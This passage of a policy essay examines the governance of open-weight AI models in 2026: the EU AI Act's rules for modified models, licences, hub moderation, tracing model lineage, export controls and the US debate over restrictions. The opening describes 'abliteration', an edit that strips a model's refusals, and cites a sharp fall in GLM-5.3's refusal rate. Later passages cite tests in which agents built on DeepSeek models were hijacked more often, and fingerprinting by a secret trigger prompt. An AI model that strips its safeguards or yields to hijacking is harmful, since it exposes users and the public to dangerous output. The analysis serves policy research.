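The high limit spares small firms a lot of paperwork, and no regulator could examine every derivative. But computing power is a poor guide to how much a change affects safety. "Abliteration", which edits a model to weaken its refusals, takes only a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the model. Anthropic used it on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and Kumari reports that the model's refusal rate fell from above 90 per cent to about 3 and 2 per cent on two of three sets of harmful requests.

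The Commission could still treat a person who does this to a powerful model as a provider, because the one-third test is only indicative and removing refusals may significantly change the systemic risk. However, the FAQ presents the test as decisive. The guidelines also hold people who make large modifications responsible on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such changes affect systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of small changes. If so, and if GLM-5.3 counted as a model with systemic risk, Z.ai would have to plan for abliteration, whether or not the people who carried it out also counted as providers. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the test and says its approach may change.

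### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict access to a model, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Restricting access would work better against a paid service than against an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

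The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security and outside testing. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

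That second set could affect open models directly, because the open-source exemption doesn't cover training summaries. The Commission has not named the recipients, so outsiders can't tell how many of them publish weights. By late November, the Commission was still gathering information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic follow-up questions about safety incidents. In an open letter, several civil society groups urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement and have the Commission follow up its requests with every available step, from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what developers tell it, since the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations.

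The AI Office has opened a channel for businesses that build on a model to report problems. The German firm could use it to complain about the Chinese company, but if the open-source exemption applied, the company would not have had to give the firm any documentation.

National authorities would enforce the Act against the shop. Since August, chatbots have had to identify themselves as automated, but the shop's chatbot could have done so and still given the customer the same dangerous answer. The Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, and they probably wouldn't cover an agent that answers questions about cleaning products. Any fines would go to public authorities, so they would not pay the customer's medical costs.

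### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Chinese company trained its model with about 1/35 of the operations needed to reach California's threshold.

For models above the limit, SB 53 covers free releases as well as paid services, because its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. Any company with such a model, whatever its revenue, must publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. Only companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a detailed safety framework. The law's definition of a developer does not depend on where the company is based, but California's attorney general would find it hard to collect a penalty from a company with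 no American assets.

New York's RAISE Act, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law, also focuses on developers of very large models with revenue above $500 million. A well-funded start-up can train a dangerous model before it earns nearly that much, so revenue indicates whether a company can pay for compliance better than it indicates how risky its models are.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law would do little for one customer in hospital, even if she lived in California and the model were large enough to be covered. She would have to rely on ordinary state law on negligence and defective products.

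### Can a licence control what people do?

Most of the popular models come with few conditions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the top 500 models and found that 61.4 per cent had permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0 or MIT. Another 17.8 per cent had custom licences that restrict use, such as Meta's licence for Llama. Google's Gemma models, 3.4 per cent of the total, came with a separate use policy. Licences approved by the Open Source Initiative can't ban particular uses, so a developer that wants to ban one has to use a different kind of licence.

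Some licences require people to pass on their restrictions. Under OpenRAIL-M, which *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) describes, anyone who shares a modified version of the model must include the same or similar restrictions and a model card at least as good as the original. If the Chinese company had used this licence, the German firm and the stranger would each have had to include the ban on unsupervised safety advice, and the shop would probably have seen it.

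The stranger could have ignored that licence too, and the Chinese company might have struggled to enforce it. These licences rely on copyright, and *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) says it is unclear whether copyright protects models. The paper also cites an argument that a developer cannot sue people who got the model from someone else for breaking the restrictions, and that whoever passed it on has no obligation to enforce them. But it says private companies can be expected to comply because of the legal risk. A licence is therefore more likely to influence an established shop than an anonymous uploader or a criminal.

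Some accounts say that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which allows any use, while others say that the largest companies must first pass a security review. The MIT licence would satisfy the EU's conditions for the exemption. A review required only of the largest companies would be harder to justify, because it resembles the limits on user numbers that the Commission rejects. Z.ai could defend the review as a safety measure, but would need to explain why a large company posed more danger than a small one. The licence affects the exemption only if GLM-5.3 falls outside the systemic-risk category, since models in that category lose the exemption under any licence. Neither version of the licence would do much to deter the hackers who worry Anthropic.

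### Moderation and the ownership of the hub

A hub can enforce a licence faster than a developer can, because it can remove a model without going to court. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) records that Hugging Face removed models relating to China's leader, Xi Jinping, in 2022 and 2023. Hugging Face at first redacted the record of a removal request, then restored part of it after press coverage and said that a rightsholder had made the request. Its staff cited a section of the underlying project's licence when explaining a takedown. A licence that is hard to enforce in court can therefore still give a hub a reason to remove a model.

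Hugging Face could have taken down the stranger's copy for leaving out the licence, if somebody had reported it. But a rule against unlicensed uploads would be hard to apply across the site, because most models there have no stated licence. Tse and colleagues also see hubs as a place to check users' identities and monitor use, since the developer can no longer do either. However, a hub can monitor only the download, so Hugging Face had no way of knowing what the agent told customers once the shop had copied the file to its own computer.

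Hugging Face, the main hub for open models, may not stay neutral after its purchase by Nvidia. Nvidia publishes its own models there, so it will set the rules for both its own models and its competitors', and could favour its own in search results. It also sells more chips when people run more models, so it has a reason to be slow to remove a popular one. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that Nvidia helped lead a campaign that seems to have kept open-weight models out of the American government's risk review.

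Nvidia also has good reasons to treat other developers fairly. It profits when people run Qwen or Llama on its chips, and would lose some of that business if developers left for another hub. It can afford more moderators than Hugging Face could, and it could make its decisions easier to check by publishing every removal request and the rules for ranking models.

The purchase could also affect research. Longpre and colleagues relied on Hugging Face's internal download logs for their study. Nvidia can now decide whether other researchers get similar access, including those who study Nvidia's share of the market.

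### Tracing a model's ancestry

The customer's lawyers would have to find out where the shop's model came from before they could hold anyone upstream responsible. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, studied how often this information survives. They collected the public records of 2.14 million models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified about a million links between a model and its parent. They followed 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions on their use to 133,812 descendants, and checked which of these still showed any such restrictions.

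The share fell by half every 1.31 steps:

r = 0.5^(h / 1.31)

Here r is the share of models that still show restrictions and h is the number of steps from the original. The shop's copy is two steps from the Chinese company's release. At that distance r is about 35 per cent by the formula, so the stranger's omission was quite ordinary.

Xu and colleagues also measured how often public records were complete and consistent enough to determine a model's status. They put the limit, or "governance horizon", at seven steps, where the records are good enough for 9 per cent of models. That limit makes the records sound more useful than they are, because the share is only 38 per cent after one step. A missing restriction does not prove that anyone broke the rules. The original terms may still be legally binding, but a shop can't follow them if it has no way of finding them.

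Software packages keep this information better. In PyPI, the main collection of Python packages, licences also became less restrictive over the first two steps, but then levelled off. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to packages' machine-readable lists of the software they depend on. The comparison is rough because they measured how strict the software licences were, not whether the licences contained ethical restrictions.

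They also simulated new rules for the hub. If copies automatically inherited the strictest terms of their parents, the horizon would not move until the hub enforced the rule for more than half of the models with missing information. Many families have no stated terms to inherit. Requiring a declared licence for every model, with restrictive terms as the default, worked better. Applying this rule to three-quarters of the models with missing information extended the horizon from seven steps to about 20 on average. The simulation assumes that the declarations are accurate, but the stranger might have chosen the first licence on the list without checking that it was correct.

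Fingerprints don't depend on an uploader's honesty. A developer can, for example, train a model to give a secret reply to a secret prompt, then try the prompt on a suspected copy. Other methods compare models to infer which one a copy descends from. Tse and colleagues say that such techniques can be defeated with some effort but still make anonymous misuse harder. The stranger in the example was careless and had no reason to remove a fingerprint, so one would probably have survived. But a fingerprint from the Chinese company would identify only that company, and the harm may have come from changes made by the German firm or the stranger.

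If investigators identify every version, open weights make it easier to find out what went wrong. They could ask each version the customer's question 1,000 times, using the shop's instructions. Suppose the Chinese company's model gives a dangerous answer twice, the German firm's fine-tuned version 40 times and the stranger's compressed version 50 times. Fine-tuning would account for about four-fifths of the increase, and the firm would struggle to blame the stranger. If the firm had deleted its version and nobody had kept a copy, investigators could not separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of compression.

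## Should governments restrict or promote open weights?

Liability rules mostly take effect after someone is harmed. Governments can also act earlier, by testing models, limiting what developers may publish, or paying for safer alternatives. In July 2026, reports that American officials might ban Chinese open-weight models set off a public dispute among AI companies. None of the main companies involved called for a ban. They disagreed mainly about how risky open models are and whether the most capable ones should have to pass safety tests before release.

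### The July letter and the replies

The dispute followed the release of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American models without permission. On 24 July, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang used his first post on X to share an open letter defending open weights.

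Counts of the signatories differ because companies kept joining. The first version of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. PPC Land gives 77 in its article on Anthropic's reply of 27 July. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft reported more than 270 a day later.

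The signatories asked Washington to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and tests, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also wanted lawmakers to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying. They accepted that developers lose control of published weights, but argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure.

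In Anthropic's published reply, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argued that a ban on business use would not stop attackers, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, perhaps in secret, in which case it hardly matters whether anyone publishes weights. He proposed keeping advanced chips from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

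Amodei took the letter to claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He rejected both claims. The signatories had written more cautiously that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and they did not claim that defenders gain more. But his example from biology is a serious problem for their position, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

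OpenAI's position is less clear. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, had called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in the most advanced models. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies as sceptical of such models, but OpenAI signed the letter within days. A company can oppose a ban and still dislike competition from free models, and Ball may not have been speaking for OpenAI.

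| Party | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Opposes early restrictions and wants support for American open models | Sells more chips when more organisations run models |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Signed the letter | Rent out computing power for models, whoever trained them |
| Meta | Signed the letter | Publishes some models and wants other companies to build on them |
| OpenAI | Signed the letter | Sells closed models that compete with free ones |
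| Anthropic | Opposes a ban and wants mandatory tests | Sells closed models, and tests could slow its open competitors |
| DoorDash | Signed the letter | Uses cheap Chinese open-weight models |

All these positions except OpenAI's fit the companies' interests neatly. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, says extra scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competition. Amodei supports exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, which partly addresses this concern, but the exemption would not help Moonshot AI or Meta.

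### Relying on ordinary law

A government could rely on existing laws against hacking, fraud and unsafe products instead of adding rules for open models. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), published by Truth on the Market and the International Center for Law & Economics, makes the economic case against special treatment. It argues that free models are little threat to investment if customers keep paying for the most capable ones, and that customers who switch have decided the best models are not worth the extra money. It recommends keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely.

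This is a good reply to Ball, but it doesn't address harm to third parties. A business choosing a cheap model has no reason to consider the hospital that a criminal might attack with the same model. Ordinary law can punish the criminal only if someone finds them. A piece in Tech Policy Press also calls a ban a terrible idea, but argues that this doesn't justify exempting open models from requirements to reduce foreseeable risks.

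Ordinary law is probably enough for the small models that make up most downloads, but it is less adequate for a model that gives attackers an ability they could not get elsewhere.

### Testing before release

One option is for a developer to give a government or independent tester access to a model before publishing it. The tester looks for dangerous abilities, and a bad result delays or prevents the release. The case for testing is strongest for open models, because nobody can recall published weights.

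American policy currently does the reverse. In June Trump signed an order that lets the government access certain models in the 30 days before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the testing framework the White House showed to companies on 4 August covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that companies submit them voluntarily. The framework therefore excludes Chinese models and American open-weight models, though the government may test the latter if their abilities improve sharply. These details come from people who knew about the framework, which the White House did not plan to publish. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption.

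The government does still test Chinese open models. CAISI has assessed several, including GLM-5.3, but only after their developers had released them.

The main objection to mandatory tests is that an American law cannot make a company in Beijing submit its model. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work, and would need the Chinese government's agreement. Tests also cost money, so a badly written rule could stop small developers from publishing models. Limiting the rule to the most capable models would mostly avoid this problem.

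### A limit on dangerous abilities

A government could prohibit publishing only those models that exceed a certain level of dangerous ability, which would leave nearly everything on Hugging Face unaffected. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that policy should move beyond a choice between "open" and "closed", and an article in Just Security recommends judging open models one by one.

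Governments that limit how dangerous an open model can be would have to decide whether to raise the limit as other models improve. Suppose the United States prohibited publishing the weights of any model that could complete a browser exploit in more than 10 per cent of attempts. GLM-5.3 completed 12 per cent in Anthropic's test, so an American company could not publish an equally capable model even though attackers could already download GLM-5.3. If the law instead allowed any model no more dangerous than the best existing open model, the limit would rise whenever a foreign developer released a more dangerous one, and might eventually allow almost anything.

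A fixed limit makes more sense for dangers that no published model yet poses, such as reliably helping a beginner make a pandemic virus. A fixed limit on hacking ability would come too late to keep that ability from attackers, because at least one widely available model is already close to any limit a government might choose.

### What export controls can reach

Export controls can be very effective while a developer still holds the weights. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The same order would have had little effect on models people were running on their own computers.

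| Target of the control | Before the weights are public | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Can stop the developer from sending them abroad | Can deter new uploads, but not remove existing copies |
| Chips | Can slow training | Can slow the developer's next model and limit how many people can run this one |
| The developer | Can cut it off from suppliers and customers | Can do the same, while the model stays in use |
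| Domestic hosting companies | Have nothing to host yet | Can stop them from renting out the model |

Khawam argues that controls can still work if governments apply them at the right "chokepoints". Amodei thinks chips are the best chokepoint, because China cannot make enough advanced chips itself, and a shortage would slow the development of both secret military models and public ones. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies with American headquarters, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

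Chip controls slow useful and dangerous models alike, and China has threatened countermeasures. Just Security points out that controls on the weights themselves would require developers to check who was downloading a model, which would end open access, and that these checks would do little about domestic misuse. Washington has also discussed more direct measures against Chinese models. Lawfare mentions sanctions and liability for companies that host them. These measures could reduce business use but wouldn't affect a criminal with a private copy.

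### Paying for safer open models

A government that can't prevent people from using Chinese models could help produce better alternatives. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that developing safer open-weight models should be an American priority. Public money could pay for computing power, training data and independent tests.

American companies would probably use a good American alternative to Chinese open models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) discusses a November report by two House committees that examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. All three companies said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. The committees found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, but did not calculate the cost of running open models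 on a company's own machines. Uren finds the report vague about security risks but agrees that the United States should build up its own open models.

There is also evidence that some open models are safer for their users than others. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites a 2025 CAISI study in which agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents built on two closed American models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss was at least as resistant to hijacking as every DeepSeek model. In a separate test by the security company CrowdStrike, DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe flaws when the prompt mentioned subjects such as Tibet or the Uyghurs.

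But resistance to hijacking mainly protects people who leave the safeguards in place, and a more capable public model would also help attackers. Companies are already expanding the supply of open-weight models. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* reports that Amazon has released its first. Public money might so do the most good in work that companies have less reason to pay for, such as shared tests and safeguards that survive tampering.

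### Antitrust protection in exchange for releases

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes that Congress create a "safe harbor", a legal protection for laboratories that share information about attacks and attempts to distil their models. In exchange, laboratories that used it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. Leading laboratories want to share this information, but antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors. Just Security reports that the law is too unclear for companies' lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts about security.

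Regular releases would let businesses plan around American models. The institute says American open releases are now unpredictable one-offs, and their licences are often stricter than those of Chinese releases. Among models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81 per cent of Chinese releases have an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29 per cent of American ones.

The difficulty is finding a suitable model to publish. The institute says it must be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives and safe enough to release, without threatening the developer's intellectual property, and admits that few models may qualify. The number could shrink further, because an American model may soon have to match GLM-5.3 to compete for programmers, and evaluators already consider GLM-5.3 useful to hackers. A fixed schedule could also pressure evaluators to approve a model that customers were waiting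 for. A laboratory that did not want to publish could give up the legal protection.

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a smaller but compulsory version. Large laboratories would have to publish small "analog" models, distilled from their largest models and trained in a similar way, so that outside researchers could study safety. These would create less risk, but would be unlikely to replace Kimi K3 in a company's products.

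### Does openness prevent concentrated power?

Openness limits a supplier's power over its customers. Anthropic's customers lost access to two models in June because the American government sent one company an order. If they had held the weights, they could have kept using the models. Several companies can also host a published model, and competition between them pushes the price towards the cost of running it.

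Openness has less effect on who controls the next model. Few companies can afford to train the strongest models, and a university that adapts Qwen has no say in what Alibaba publishes next. Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build such models, so they will adapt open ones to local languages and laws. Adapting models gives them more control over how they use AI, but they probably still depend on Nvidia for chips.

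Ball fears that openness could concentrate power in the state. He argues that if free models made training unprofitable, governments would end up providing AI as "digital public infrastructure". This is possible, but closed models still account for nearly all the revenue in the available estimates. Open models have also made more difference to programmers than to the general public. UA.News reports that Chinese laboratories processed 73 per cent of tokens on OpenRouter in the week to 3 December, while American models had 81 per cent of the app download market in the third quarter.

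Openness also does little to limit the government power that worries Amodei. A repressive state can download a published model as easily as a dissident can, and can run it on thousands of chips. It can also train a stronger model and keep it secret. The argument about concentrated power is therefore a good reason to give customers and smaller countries alternatives to a few suppliers, but it gives little reason to expect openness to restrain a powerful state.

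### What if another country publishes an equal model?

If the United States banned the release of an open-weight model and a Chinese company released an equally capable one, attackers would use the Chinese model. American developers would lose customers and the public would be no safer. Just Security adds that ending American open-weight development would probably not slow China, and would steer other countries towards Chinese models.

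This argument is convincing for most of the open models American companies now publish, since Chinese companies already offer models that are as good or better. It is much less convincing for the strongest closed models, because publishing one would give attackers something they can't download anywhere. Keeping such a model closed stops being useful once an equal foreign model appears, but by then defenders have had time to fix flaws.

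The argument also applies only to limits on publication. A country can require hosting companies to watch for abuse, or DNA suppliers to screen orders, regardless of what other countries publish. DNA screening helps against misuse of every model, including foreign ones. A second article in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that the United States cannot risk regulating AI because China will not.

Finally, the argument assumes that the other country will publish. If American and Chinese officials both reason this way, neither country will adopt a limit that both might prefer. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons because they would endanger China too. Cooperation on limiting AI-assisted hacking seems less likely, since both governments may want that ability themselves.

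### Where things stood in December 2026

The main American bill, Representative Gabe Evans's Open-Source AI Leadership Act, would encourage the use of qualifying American open models at home and abroad, and require regular public notices on the risks of models from "foreign adversaries". *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, calls this a double standard. The bill advanced in Congress at the start of September but does not appear to have become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill not enacted before the new Congress begins in January will lapse.

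A broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would give CAISI a legal basis and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that CAISI would evaluate AI systems and write voluntary standards. The largest developers would have to report serious safety incidents, and states could no longer regulate how companies develop the most advanced models.

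The White House says it strongly supports open-weight models, but it has taken few practical steps. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, notes that the administration left them off its August list of 15 critical technologies. Its support did affect Nvidia's leadership. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting an affair, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Trump and Vice-President Vance intervened partly because they saw him as the protector of American open-weight models.

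Officials are less friendly towards Chinese models. In November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing whether to make American companies disclose when they use Chinese models, but it was unclear whether the plan would go ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb, which the plan would affect, said it used only a few Chinese models and ran them through American providers. The chairs of the two House committees behind the November report want to bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. As of November, the administration had threatened sanctions over distillation but had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company.

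China's internet regulator stressed the risks of open-source models in its 2025 framework for technical standards, but Chinese companies have since published much more capable ones. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks and presented the delay as its own decision.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The official passages quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not mention open weights. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. When Presidents Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen nine days later, Xi called for coordination on safety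 and Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Talks on testing could eventually cover open models, but American negotiators would find it hard to ask China to test them before release while their own government exempts them.
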